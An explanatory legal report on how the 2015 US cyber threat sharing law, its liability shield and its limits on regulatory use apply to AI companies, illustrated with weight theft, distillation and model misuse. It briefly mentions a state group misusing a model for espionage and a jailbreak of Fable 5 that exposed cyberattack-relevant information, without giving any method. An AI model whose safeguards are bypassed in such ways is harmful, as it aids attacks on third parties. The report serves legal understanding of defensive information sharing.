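# Legal protections for voluntary cyber threat sharing and how they apply to AI companies

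## What is voluntary cyber threat sharing, and why is it legally risky?

Voluntary cyber threat sharing means telling others about a cyberattack, or a weakness that could lead to one, when no law requires it. The main US law on the subject is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act). It protects companies from lawsuits and antitrust claims over certain data they share, and it protects that data from public disclosure and some uses by regulators. Congress has let the 2015 Act lapse more than once, and each time has revived it only for a short period.

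The protections cover two kinds of data. A "cyber threat indicator" is information necessary to describe or identify a type of threat, weakness or attack method listed in the Act. A "defensive measure" is an action, device or technique applied to an information system to detect, prevent or mitigate a known or suspected threat or vulnerability. A filter that blocks mail from a malicious address is one example.

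Many people call the Act "CISA", as Biometric Update's *Will Congress reaffirm US cyber threat sharing framework before it's too late?* does. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which Congress created within the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) in 2018, three years after it passed the Act, has the same initials. The agency can keep operating when the Act lapses.

Voluntary sharing also differs from mandatory incident reporting. Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), certain companies will have to report cyber incidents and ransom payments to the government once a final rule takes effect. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), information under the 2015 Act moves continually between companies and agencies, ideally early enough to stop an attack, while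 a CIRCIA report goes to the government after the event. A company could be required to report an attack and also choose to warn its competitors about it.

### What companies share, and with whom

Much of what companies share is traces that attackers leave behind. The simplest is an address, such as the IP address of a machine that sent malware or the domain name of a fake login page. Another is a malware fingerprint, or "hash", which is a short string computed from a file. Other companies can compute hashes of their own files and look for a match without handling the malware. Descriptions of attack methods tend to stay useful for longer, because an attacker can change an address in minutes but needs more time to change methods. Companies also share vulnerabilities (flaws that would let an intruder in) and countermeasures that worked.

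The recipients may be government agencies, security firms or other companies. Direct competitors are often the best source of threat information, since the same criminals tend to target all of them. Many industries also have an information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC, which pools its members' reports and sends out alerts. President Clinton called for these centers in a 1998 directive, and the finance industry opened one in October 1999. *Critical Information Infrastructure Protection and the Law* (National Research Council, 2003) reports that members of the finance ISAC could report anonymously, and that the ISAC gave no government agency, regulator or police force access to their data.

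Pooling reports helps because a single victim sees little of what is happening. Daniel Woolley, whose company ran the finance centre, told a June 2000 hearing that a company under attack often cannot tell whether it is the only target or whether someone is attacking its whole industry (House Committee on Government Reform, *H.R. 4246, The Cyber Security Information Act of 2000*, 2001). Reports from several companies can settle that question and show others what to block. The gain is largest for organisations that cannot afford their own analysts. Biometric Update reported that small hospitals, water utilities and school systems rely heavily on shared alerts.

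The company that shares gets little of this benefit itself. Testimony from The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, called threat information a "classic public good", which everyone can use whether or not they helped to pay for it. Markets tend to undersupply such goods. A company under attack has no obvious reason to publicise the attack so that its rivals can avoid it, and if its lawyers see even a small legal risk in doing so, it will find it easier to stay silent.

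### The ILOVEYOU virus

Supporters of legal protection still cite the ILOVEYOU virus, which spread around the world on 4 May 2000. It came as an email attachment that looked like a love letter. When someone opened it on a Windows machine, it mailed itself to every entry in the user's Outlook address books and overwrote picture, music and video files. News estimates of the damage ran from $5 billion to $15 billion worldwide, figures that Malphrus (2000) of the Federal Reserve called "guestimates" in *The "I Love You" computer virus and the financial services industry*.

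Two weeks later, Jack Brock of the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, gave senators a timeline of the warnings in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Brock, 2000). The finance centre posted an alert to its members at about 3 a.m. Eastern time. At 5:45 a.m. someone in private industry told the National Infrastructure Protection Center, the FBI unit responsible for national warnings, which spent the next two hours trying to confirm the report. The unit waited until two Defense Department sources said the virus was spreading through their systems before it alerted the office responsible for warning civilian agencies. It posted nothing on its own website until 11 a.m. Of the 20 agencies GAO asked, 12 had first heard about the virus from their own users and two from the federal warning office.

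*America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, blames legal fear for the finance centre's not directly alerting the relevant agencies to the virus, which it knew about hours before the government did. The record from 2000 supports only part of that account. Woolley told the House that fears of publicity and antitrust liability had shaped the centre, so legal caution may explain some of the gap between 3 a.m. and 5:45 a.m. It cannot explain the two hours that followed, when the FBI unit already had the warning. Nextgov's *Cybersentries assailed again* (2000) reported that Brock blamed the late response mainly on poor coordination among federal bodies.

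Law also does not explain why so few of the finance centre's member firms reported the virus. Gregory Baer, an assistant Treasury secretary, said that the others were too busy or assumed that everyone knew. He added that the centre's paging system had failed to reach some members (International Information Programs, *U.S. Government Officials Describe Computer Virus Damage Control*, 2000).

The push for legal protection began before the virus. Representative Tom Davis had introduced a bill on 12 April 2000, which the Congressional Record (2000) describes as offering protection from public records requests, civil litigation and antitrust law. GAO thought the bill would remove barriers, but its *Critical Infrastructure Protection* added that sharing among federal agencies had not been working well. More than a year later, the FBI unit had a two-way arrangement with only one industry centre,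 for electric power, as Senator Dianne Feinstein noted in the Senate Committee on the Judiciary's *Improving Our Ability to Fight Cybercrime* (2002). A liability law can make companies more willing to share information, but it does little about an agency that is slow to act on it.

### The legal risks before 2015

The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity and Information Sharing* contains the fullest list of the risks. It was published in March 2015, nine months before Congress passed the Act. It also cites a survey of more than 700 IT security practitioners, half of whom gave potential liability as the main reason for not joining a sharing scheme. Some of the risks on the list were much more serious than others.

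**Wiretap and privacy claims** raised the hardest questions. The federal Wiretap Act bars intercepting the contents of messages in transit, with criminal penalties and civil damages for violations, and scanning email for malicious text can count as interception. A provider may intercept and disclose messages when necessary to protect its own rights or property. But the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel and several courts have held that this exception does not cover protecting anyone else, which is the purpose of threat sharing. Interception is also allowed with consent, and federal law requires it from only one party. However, eight states generally required consent from both parties, which for a malicious message would include the attacker.

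The Stored Communications Act restricts companies that offer messaging, data storage or data processing to the public. With certain exceptions, they may not disclose the contents of stored messages to anyone, and they may not give customer records to the government. An email provider could probably tell another company which address had sent a virus, because an address is not content. It was less clear whether the provider could tell the government. The Justice Department thought a virus's technical characteristics were not customer records, but one commentator warned that many people thought the ban covered even malware code and attackers' IP addresses. A company that ran email only for its own staff faced much less legal risk, because it did not serve the public.

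**Antitrust claims.** Competitors who exchange information can be suspected of fixing prices or shutting out a rival, and a private plaintiff who wins an antitrust case collects three times its damages. The risk for ordinary threat sharing was small. Courts would probably have weighed its benefits against any harm to competition, and in April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in a joint statement that sharing technical threat data was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. But the statement did not bind private plaintiffs, and no court had ruled directly on the question.

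Sharing threat warnings can create evidence for customers and shareholders who sue after a data breach. A customer has to show, among other things, that the company could have foreseen the attack, and a warning the company had sent or received would help show that. Shareholders could use the same evidence against directors, as they might have done in the suit that followed the 2013 breach at Target. The Congressional Research Service nevertheless rated the added risk from negligence suits as fairly minimal, because courts often dismiss claims for purely financial loss. Ty Sagalow (2002), a board member of the finance centre, told the Senate that a company that criticised a security product might also face a defamation suit from its maker, and that one that gave away costly research might be sued by its own shareholders.

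**Public release.** Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone may request records that a federal agency holds, including records that came from a company. FOIA exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and in 1992 a federal appeals court held that this exemption covers material a company submits voluntarily and does not customarily make public. David Sobel of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told the House in 2000 that the existing exemption was enough and that new wording would only bring years of litigation. Companies replied that court rulings can change and that blocking a release costs money. The National Research Council recorded a more specific worry, that if someone requests a list of every firm with a certain flaw, a firm that goes to court to stop the release reveals that it has the flaw. In 2002 Congress added an exemption for information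 about critical infrastructure submitted voluntarily to the Department of Homeland Security, but it covered only systems vital to the country, and its paperwork slowed sharing.

**Loss of secrecy and privilege.** A business secret is legally protected only while its owner takes reasonable steps to guard it, and sharing it voluntarily can end that protection. Courts also generally treat voluntary disclosure to an outsider as a waiver of attorney-client privilege, which keeps a client's confidential exchanges with a lawyer out of court. Lawyers often direct the investigation of a breach so that the privilege will cover its findings. A company that shared those findings risked having to give them to the people suing it.

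**Use by regulators.** Perhaps the main worry about sharing with the government was that regulators would use the information against the company. If a company told DHS about a breach, the FTC, which brings cases over poor data security, might investigate it, or the Securities and Exchange Commission might ask why it had not told investors first. The fear had some basis. In 2010 the FTC opened an investigation of a medical laboratory, LabMD, after a security company told the government that billing data on nearly 9,000 patients were accessible on a file-sharing network. The case shows that regulators will act on shared data, but LabMD had not shared the information itself, so it remains unclear how they would treat a company that came forward.

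These were mostly risks of having to fight a lawsuit, and much less often of losing one. Sobel proposed teaching companies what the law already said. Woolley thought perception mattered as much as the law, and he had the better argument about what companies would actually do. A company gains little from warning others, and Sagalow told senators that general counsels would advise against any disclosure that might cost their company money. The 2015 Act addresses this reluctance with a liability shield, which requires courts to dismiss lawsuits over monitoring and sharing that meet the Act's conditions.

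### What an AI company has to share

Like any other firm, an AI company runs networks and its employees receive fraudulent emails, so it holds **ordinary intrusion data**, meaning the addresses, malware fingerprints and methods of attackers who try to break in.

It also has an unusual asset to guard: model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer. **Signs of access to model weights** are records suggesting that someone has accessed or tried to access them, such as a login to the storage system from an unfamiliar account or a very large outgoing transfer.

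**Model misuse data** are the prompts, outputs, account details and usage patterns that show someone using a model to do harm. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of an espionage campaign, with people only supervising. CNAS notes that Anthropic detected the campaign through its own monitoring. The targets of such campaigns may not know which tool the attacker used, and the developer may hold the best record of what happened.

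Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. Developers object when a competitor does this at scale and without permission. Signs of distillation include unusual query patterns, abuse of the model's API, and groups of accounts that appear to be coordinating to extract answers.

Intrusion data and signs of access to weights fit the older kind of threat sharing, in which a company describes an attack on its own machines. Misuse data fit less well because the victims are usually elsewhere and much of the evidence consists of customers' conversations, the kind of material that made communications privacy law such an obstacle before 2015. A company distilling a rival's model may not break into anything, but instead open paid accounts and violate the terms of service. The 2015 Act does not specifically address AI, and CNAS argues that companies cannot be certain which of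 these data it covers.

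## When does the 2015 Act protect a company from lawsuits?

Section 1503 of the 2015 Act lets companies monitor computer systems, defend them and share threat data, even where another law would forbid it. Section 1505, the liability shield, protects companies from lawsuits over only some of those activities, so a company can follow the Act exactly and still have to defend itself in court.

Both sections are in Title 6 of the U.S. Code. The fullest official explanation of them is *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024), which DHS and the Justice Department wrote. Both departments say it does not have the force of law, so a court could read the Act differently. The April 2024 edition was still the latest in October 2025, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025).

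### What does the Act allow companies to do?

Section 1503 contains separate permissions for monitoring, defending and sharing. Each applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law".

A company may monitor its own systems, and those of another organisation if that organisation consents in writing. The U.S. Code's definition of "monitor" covers acquiring, identifying, scanning or possessing information that a system stores, processes or carries. This permission should remove much of the wiretap problem companies faced before 2015. A security firm that scans a client's email needs the client's written consent, but not the consent of everyone who writes to the client.

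A company may also operate defensive measures on its own systems to protect its own rights or property. With written consent, it may do the same on another organisation's systems to protect that organisation. Defensive measures do not include anything that destroys, disables, gives unauthorised access to or substantially harms a system or data belonging to someone who has not consented. When Congress passed the Act, it explained that this rules out "hacking back". If a thief copied an AI company's model weights, the company could block the thief's address on its own network, but the Act would not allow it to break into the thief's server and delete the copy.

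The word "substantially" allows some side effects on other networks. For instance, a rule that blocks an attacker's address may also block innocent people who use the same address. But DHS and the Justice Department note that a measure that gives a company unauthorised access to someone else's system falls outside the definition even if it does no substantial harm.

A company may share and receive cyber threat indicators and defensive measures, whether with any other company or with the federal government. Foreign companies generally count as permitted recipients, but foreign governments do not. A company can still warn a foreign government if other law allows it, but the Act will not protect the company for doing so.

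All three permissions require a "cybersecurity purpose", which means protecting an information system, or the information on it, from a cybersecurity threat or a security vulnerability. Whether sharing the same information meets this test can depend on why someone shares it. DHS and the Justice Department give the example of a software supplier that attackers have compromised. A researcher who names the supplier to companies that use its product, so that they can check their own systems, has a cybersecurity purpose, but a rival that names the supplier to sell its own product does not. The agencies add that publishing a victim's name widely is less likely to qualify than giving it to people who can act on it.

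A company that shares or receives data under the Act must also keep the data secure and obey any lawful restrictions the supplier placed on its use. Before sharing an indicator, the company must remove personal information it knows is not directly related to the threat. It must also share only material that meets the Act's definitions. The full contents of a hacked computer's hard drive or network logs sent in bulk would probably not meet them, although indicators taken from either could.

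A company that breaks these conditions loses the Act's protections for that sharing, but the Act does not make the sharing illegal or give anyone a new right to sue. Other law then applies to the sharing as if the Act did not exist.

### Which other laws does the Act override?

DHS and the Justice Department read "notwithstanding any other provision of law" as overriding any conflicting federal law, whether civil or criminal. This reading is broad, but the words support it. Under it, neither the Wiretap Act nor the Stored Communications Act can forbid what § 1503 allows if the company meets all the conditions.

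Under a separate provision, 6 U.S.C. § 1507(k), the Act supersedes any state or local law that "restricts or otherwise expressly regulates" an activity the Act authorises. State law therefore cannot stop a company from sharing a qualifying indicator on privacy grounds, or from scanning its own traffic for malware without the consent of everyone involved. The Act leaves state rules about law enforcement practices in force.

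The Act does not override current or future contracts or terms of service (section 1507(g)). This is a serious limit for an AI company, because its relationship with users rests on terms of service and, for business customers, often on a negotiated agreement about who may see their data. If the company has promised never to disclose a customer's prompts, the Act does not release it from that promise. The safest course is to reserve a right to share threat data when writing the contract.

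### Which lawsuits must a court dismiss?

*Protection from liability* (2024), a section of the U.S. Code, bars lawsuits over qualifying activities ("no cause of action shall lie or be maintained in any court") and requires courts to dismiss them promptly. The qualifying activities are monitoring and sharing or receiving an indicator or a defensive measure, when done under § 1503. The protection is not limited to particular kinds of claim, so it should apply to negligence and defamation suits as well as suits under privacy statutes.

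The Act protects only a "private entity" from lawsuits. The term includes a company's officers, employees and agents, so a plaintiff cannot get around the protection by suing the head of security personally. It also includes public bodies that supply water, gas or electricity. Other state and local agencies get most of the Act's protections but not this one.

An earlier version of the bill would have let courts hear cases against companies that had acted with gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The final Act has no such exception, so a plaintiff has to argue that the company did not meet the conditions for protection, for example because the data was not a cyber threat indicator or because the company knew it was sharing irrelevant personal information.

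These arguments could take time to resolve. Section 1505 requires prompt dismissal only of suits over conduct "in accordance with" the Act. It does not specify who must prove that the conduct met this standard, or whether the plaintiff may demand documents from the company before the court decides. A company with written procedures and a record of what it removed before sharing will have a better chance of ending a case early.

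### Why are defensive measures different?

A company can share a defensive measure with the full protection of § 1505, but the section does not mention operating one. If the company runs the measure on its own network and someone sues over the result, § 1505 does not require a court to dismiss the case. A legal memo on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Federal Guidance on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2016), pointed out this gap within three months of the Act's passage.

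Some summaries of the Act describe its liability protection too broadly. The Congressional Research Service's May 2026 update, for example, includes "implementing protective actions" among the protected activities. The wording of § 1505 does not support that unless the protective action is itself a form of monitoring or sharing.

Suppose attackers use rented servers to search an AI company's network for a way to reach its model weights. The company blocks all traffic from the firm that rents out the servers. One of that firm's innocent customers can no longer reach the AI company's service, loses business, and sues. The AI company can argue that § 1503 permitted it to block the traffic "notwithstanding any other provision of law", and it may well win. But it has to raise this as a defence in an ordinary lawsuit. If the customer has a contract with the AI company, the defence may fail, because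 the Act does not override contracts.

If the AI company then sends its blocking rule to another AI developer, § 1505 protects both companies from a suit over the sharing, but it does not protect the second company from a suit over activating the rule.

### What is the DHS channel?

Companies can share with each other by any route and keep their protection from lawsuits. When they share with the federal government, 6 U.S.C. § 1505 protects them only if they follow the rules in § 1504(c)(1)(B), which in most cases means using the DHS channel.

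CISA, the DHS agency, runs the channel. A company can send an indicator by email, through a form on CISA's website, or by connecting its computers to a service called Automated Indicator Sharing. It does not need any special wording to claim the Act's protection. The automated service is free but takes some setting up, so it suits companies that share often. CISA's *Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS)* lists the steps, which include accepting terms of use, installing software that handles a standard data format, getting a security certificate and signing a connection agreement.

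DHS must automatically pass data sent this way to the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Justice and the Treasury, and to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Indicators in the automated service also go to its other participants, including private companies and foreign government partners. CISA does not tell those participants who supplied an indicator unless the supplier agrees.

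There are two exceptions to the rule that a company must use the channel:

- A company may talk to any federal agency about an indicator that it has already shared, in order to describe the threat or to develop a defensive measure against it.
- A regulated company may communicate with its own federal regulator about a cybersecurity threat, whether or not it has shared anything before. A bank could go straight to its banking regulator, for example.

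Even under these exceptions, the Act protects a company from lawsuits only for sharing indicators and defensive measures. If the company also tells the agency about its finances or its other customers, the Act does not protect that disclosure.

After giving Congress 30 days' notice and an explanation, the President may also create a second channel by choosing another agency to receive indicators on the same terms as DHS. The Act excludes the Department of Defense, expressly including the National Security Agency (NSA). Commerce is on the list of eligible agencies. The 2024 guidance describes only the DHS channel.

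### Does it matter who receives the indicator?

An AI company might find that someone has tried to log in to the storage system that holds its model weights, using a password stolen by malware. The company wants to share the malware's fingerprint and the IP address behind the attempt, and it has four possible recipients. It has removed the employee's name, is keeping the data secure, and wants to help others block the attack.

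| Recipient | Permission that overrides other laws | Liability shield | Protection from FOIA requests, regulatory use and loss of privilege |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another company | Yes | Yes | No, unless the recipient passes it to the government under the Act |
| The DHS channel | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The FBI or NSA directly | Yes | Only as follow-up to an indicator already shared | Yes |
| The Center for AI Standards and Innovation directly | Yes | Only as follow-up to an indicator already shared, or if the center is the company's regulator | Yes |

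If the company warns a rival AI developer, the shield against lawsuits covers both the sender and the recipient, and an exemption from antitrust law also applies. The protections against public records requests and regulators do not yet apply, because no government body has the data. They start to apply if the rival passes the indicator to DHS under the Act.

Under the Act, sharing information with the federal government does not waive legal privilege or trade secret protection, but this rule does not cover sharing between companies. A fingerprint and an IP address are unlikely to be privileged, but a lawyer's analysis of the attack might be, so the company should leave it out of a warning to a rival.

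Sending the indicator to an information sharing and analysis center works the same way, since most of these centers are private. If the center later mishandles the indicator, for example by sending it to DHS in a way that breaks the Act's conditions, DHS and the Justice Department think only the center loses its protection from lawsuits. Their guidance treats each transfer as a separate act of sharing, so each sharer must meet the conditions itself.

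A company that shares an indicator through **the DHS channel** is protected from lawsuits over the sharing and gets the full set of protections for data in government hands. Agencies must withhold the indicator from FOIA requesters, and regulators may not use it to bring an enforcement action over the company's lawful activities. The indicator also goes to the departments that contain the FBI, the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, though the right person in each may not notice it.

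If the company emails the indicator directly to an FBI agent, § 1503 still makes the sharing lawful, and the same limits on public release and regulatory use apply. But the Act does not protect the company from lawsuits over the sharing, even if the FBI immediately forwards the indicator to DHS. The same is true of sharing with the NSA, and the President could not change this by giving the NSA its own channel.

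Section 1504 makes the DHS channel the process for indicators that arrive by email or other electronic media, through a web form or over an automated connection, but it does not mention phone calls or meetings. A company could therefore argue that describing an indicator to an FBI agent over the phone does not conflict with the section and is protected from lawsuits. Under the guidance, however, only sharing through the channel or under one of the two exceptions is protected. A company would be unwise to rely on the argument when it could email CISA first.

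The lack of liability protection may matter less than it seems when a company shares information with the FBI. The Act expressly leaves companies free to report crimes and help federal investigations, and DHS and the Justice Department say that sharing with law enforcement generally raises no liability issues, particularly when a company reports an actual or attempted crime. This is reassuring for a company describing a break-in to its own network, but less so for one whose report includes customers' messages. A customer could sue over the disclosure, and the company would have to prove in court that the Act allowed it.

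**The Center for AI Standards and Innovation.** The center is part of the Department of Commerce, so the Act treats it as part of the federal government. It may be the office best able to understand an attack on model weights. But, as with the FBI, the Act does not protect an AI company from lawsuits for sending an indicator directly to the center. The exception for regulators would apply only if the center were the company's "Federal regulatory authority", and nothing in the Act gives it that status.

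A company can stay protected from lawsuits when it works with the FBI or the center by first emailing the indicator to CISA, which puts it in the DHS channel. The company can then call the FBI or the center to explain the threat and work on a defence, and the exception for follow-up conversations will cover the indicators it discusses. If it finds a new and unrelated indicator during the call, it should send that to CISA too. The President could also let AI companies deal directly with Commerce by designating the department to run a second channel, without new legislation.

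### Does a company have to share, or act on what it receives?

Under section 1505(c), the Act creates no duty to share an indicator, or to warn anyone or act after receiving one. Under section 1507, the Act does not make a company liable for choosing not to take part. The government cannot use the Act to demand information, and it cannot require a company to share indicators as a condition of a grant or contract. It also cannot withhold indicators from a company because the company has shared none.

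Under these rules, a small company that joins an automated service and receives more alerts than its staff can read does not break the Act by missing one. However, the rules do not cancel duties under other laws, such as a requirement to report a breach or a general duty to take reasonable care of customers' data. Submitting an indicator through the automated service will not usually satisfy a reporting requirement, because the service's standard fields hold less detail than regulators want.

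### What does the shield leave open?

The largest gap in the Act's protection is that it doesn't cover lawsuits over the breach itself. Suppose attackers steal users' conversations from an AI company, and the company promptly shares the attackers' addresses with DHS and its competitors. Nobody can successfully sue the company for sharing the addresses, but the users can still sue it for failing to protect their conversations, because that claim is about its security, not its monitoring or sharing.

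Companies have long worried that a warning could become evidence in such a suit, and the Act only partly addresses this. A plaintiff cannot sue a company for receiving a warning, but nothing in § 1505 stops the plaintiff from using the warning to prove a different claim. A separate DHS programme for Protected Critical Infrastructure Information bars direct use of its submissions in civil cases without the submitter's consent. The guidance presents this as a protection that the 2015 Act does not offer.

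A claim for breach of contract may also survive. Section 1507 provides that nothing in the Act supersedes a contract, and this rule applies to the whole Act, including the liability protection in § 1505. A company can therefore probably still owe damages for breaking a promise of confidentiality. The opposite reading is arguable, because § 1505 read alone blocks every "cause of action" over qualifying sharing, which would include a contract claim. The protection would also do little for companies with long terms of service if every contract overrode it.

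The date of the sharing matters too. Under § 1510, the Act's protections continue after it expires for anything a company did while it was in force. Sharing during a lapse is riskier because the protection comes only from the Act, and the company would not have it even if the DHS channel were still open. The channel may still be open, since CISA told the DHS Office of Inspector General (2025) that it had no near-term plan to end the automated service even if the Act expired. Congress made the February 2026 renewal retroactive to 30 September 2025, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, but a company that shared data before the renewal could not have known that Congress would do this.

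Courts have given companies little help on these questions. No decision applying § 1505 is easy to find on the open web, though some may exist in case-law databases. DHS and the Justice Department cite none in their 2024 guidance, issued more than eight years after the Act passed. They cite only a 1979 Supreme Court decision, to explain that their guidance is not law. There may be few decisions because the shield deters people from suing, because they rarely find out who shared what, or because ordinary threat sharing would have led to few lawsuits anyway. For now, a company's lawyers have to judge the shield mainly from its wording and from guidance that does not bind courts.

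## What can the government do with the information it receives?

Once a company has given the federal government a cyber threat indicator or defensive measure, 6 U.S.C. § 1504(d) controls who may see it and what officials may do with it. The rules apply whichever agency receives it, whether or not it came through the DHS channel.

In the earlier example, an AI company finds someone trying to access its model weights with a stolen password. Suppose the company's report describes the malware, the address the attempt came from and a weakness in its storage system.

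### How much stays confidential?

**Privilege and trade secrets.** Giving an indicator to the government does not waive "any applicable privilege or protection provided by law, including trade secret protection". DHS and the Justice Department read this as covering attorney-client privilege and the protection for lawyers' work product, under both federal and state law. The AI company could explain as much of its storage design as it needs to describe the weakness and still claim the design as a trade secret. But the rule preserves only protection that already exists, so sending a server log to DHS does not make it privileged.

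**Proprietary information.** The government must treat an indicator as the company's commercial, financial and proprietary information, but only if the company designates it as such. An industry sharing center can also make the designation if the company has authorised it in writing. The AI company should therefore label its report before sending it. Congress expected agencies to keep sharing and using labelled information for cybersecurity, so the label will not confine the report to one office.

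**Public records.** Agencies must withhold indicators from FOIA requesters "without discretion", so an official who thinks the public should know about the attempted theft is not allowed to release the report. State and local records laws cannot force its release either. The company does not have to show that the report contains confidential commercial information, only that it is an indicator shared under the Act. However, the exemption applies to records requests, so some of the same facts could come out in court if prosecutors charged the thief.

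**Private contacts with officials.** When an agency is writing a rule or deciding a case, "ex parte" rules may restrict private conversations between its decision-makers and interested parties, or require officials to put those conversations on the public record. Sharing an indicator does not count as such a contact. If the Commerce Department were writing a security rule for AI developers, the company could still warn the officials writing it about the attempted theft. If the company also argued against the rule on the same call, the ordinary restrictions would apply to that part of the call.

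### What may agencies use it for?

Federal agencies may disclose, keep and use indicators "solely" for the purposes in § 1504(d)(5)(A). State and local governments that receive indicators under the Act may use them for the same purposes.

| Permitted use | What it could mean after an attempted theft of weights |
|---|---|
| A cybersecurity purpose | CISA warns other AI developers about the malware and the address |
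| Identifying a cybersecurity threat, its source, or a security vulnerability | Intelligence agencies try to work out who was behind the attempt |
| Responding to, preventing or mitigating a specific threat of death, serious bodily harm or serious economic harm, including terrorism and weapons of mass destruction | Officials act on signs that the thief wanted the model in order to attack a power grid |
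| Responding to, investigating, prosecuting or preventing a serious threat to a minor, including sexual exploitation | Usually nothing, unless the evidence shows that the thief planned to use the model against children |
| Preventing, investigating, disrupting or prosecuting crimes that arise from a specific threat of death or serious harm | Prosecutors charge the people who planned the attack on the grid |
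| The same for fraud and identity theft under 18 U.S.C. §§ 1028–1030, which include computer fraud | Prosecutors charge the thief with breaking into the storage system |
| The same for espionage offences | Prosecutors consider spying charges if the thief was also after national defence secrets |
| The same for trade secret theft | Prosecutors charge the thief with trying to steal the weights |

A company's report may therefore start a criminal investigation even if the company only wants technical help. The list does not exempt the company's own staff, so if an employee sold the password, prosecutors could use the report against that employee. Privacy groups objected to these criminal uses while Congress debated the Act.

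The list omits some crimes that an AI company might expect it to include, such as export control violations. If a foreign buyer obtained the weights, prosecutors could use the company's report to bring a trade secret charge. They could use it for an export charge only if they could tie the offence to a specific threat of death or serious physical or economic harm.

### Can a regulator use it against the company?

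Section 1504(d)(5)(D) bars federal, state, tribal and local governments from using a shared indicator to regulate "the lawful activities of any non-Federal entity", including through enforcement actions. It also bars them from using the indicator to regulate anything a company does to comply with mandatory standards. Because the provision covers "any" non-federal entity, it also protects companies that did not share the indicator. For example, if a cloud provider reports an attack on an AI developer's storage, regulators may not use the report to regulate the lawful activities of either company.

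The word "lawful" limits this protection. Suppose the report shows that the AI company left users' conversations on an unsecured server, and the FTC thinks this broke consumer protection law. If the FTC is right, the company's conduct was not lawful, and the protection may not apply. DHS and the Justice Department tell companies that the Act "explicitly prohibits" using indicators in an enforcement action against them. That sentence leaves out the word "lawful", so a company should not rely on it.

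The company would have a better argument under the list of permitted uses, which does not mention punishing companies for poor security. The FTC could reply that an enforcement action serves a cybersecurity purpose because penalties make companies protect their systems. But the list would then hardly restrict security regulators, which is a good reason to doubt the FTC's reading.

An exception allows an indicator to "inform the development or implementation of regulations" on information systems if the regulator has authority "specifically relating to the prevention or mitigation of cybersecurity threats" to those systems. According to the two departments, the drafters saw this as a narrow exception that would help regulators understand the threats facing their industries. An agency with that authority might learn from several reports that thieves were reaching model weights with stolen passwords,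 and require every developer to use physical security keys. The exception would not let the agency fine the developers that sent the reports.

### Could the Commerce Department use an indicator to restrict an AI model?

On the evening of 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone. The order followed a report from Amazon. According to *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026), Amazon researchers found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards, that gave access to information useful in a cyberattack. Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem on a call with White House officials. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day.

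On 30 June, Commerce lifted the restrictions after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order on AI that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, nevertheless calls the result a "de facto" licensing system.

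If Amazon's report was a cyber threat indicator and Jassy shared it under the 2015 Act, Commerce probably could not have used it to support the order. This conclusion is a legal analysis of the Act's wording, not settled law.

Commerce would first need a permitted purpose. It could reasonably argue that keeping a hacking tool away from attackers serves a cybersecurity purpose, because doing so helps protect information systems. Commerce could also cite the danger to the financial system, which was one reason Bessent was handling the government's response to Mythos. That argument is weaker because the Act requires a "specific" threat of serious economic harm, and a jailbreak that anyone might use against any target is not obviously specific.

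The bar on regulation is a bigger obstacle. Commerce's order required a licence for serving foreign users, which Anthropic had been doing without one, and that looks like regulating a lawful activity. Serving those users without a licence became unlawful only because of the order, so the bar should still apply to the decision to issue it, though Commerce might point to that unlawfulness in its defence. The bar would apply even though the report came from Amazon, since it protects "any" company's lawful activities.

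The exception for rules probably would not help Commerce either. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce's letter to Anthropic cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in certain countries and a statute on interim controls for emerging technology essential to national security. Neither deals specifically with preventing cybersecurity threats to information systems. Commerce could argue that the letter implemented existing export regulations, but the exception covers regulations about information systems, and export regulations are about what companies may send abroad or release to foreigners.

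Commerce's best defence would be that it did not rely on Amazon's report. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, quotes a senior official who blamed the order on how Anthropic reacted to the government's concerns. A company's behaviour in a meeting is not an indicator, so the Act would not stop Commerce from acting on it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* gives a different account, in which Amazon's report apparently prompted the order and the government did no formal testing. If that account is right, it would be much harder for Commerce to show that the order did not rely on the report.

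A company might struggle to enforce the bar even if the law supports it. Section 1504 does not expressly let a company sue an agency that misuses an indicator, although it requires audits and penalties for officials who knowingly and wilfully break the rules. Commerce also sent its order as a confidential letter, which did not explain what military-intelligence uses the two models made possible. A company that cannot see an agency's evidence will find it hard to prove that the evidence included an indicator.

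### What information can regulators still use?

The Act does not stop an agency from using facts it obtains in another lawful way. Section 1507(a) preserves "otherwise lawful use" of other disclosures, even when they duplicate what a company shared under the Act. If Anthropic had confirmed the jailbreak in an ordinary meeting, or government testers had reproduced it, Commerce could have used what it learned.

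The law is less clear when an indicator prompts an agency to investigate. A company could argue that following up a report to build a case is a "use" of the report. The agency would answer that its case rests only on evidence it found itself. Section 1504 does not settle the point, and a company would be unwise to assume that the bar covers everything an agency finds after reading the company's report.

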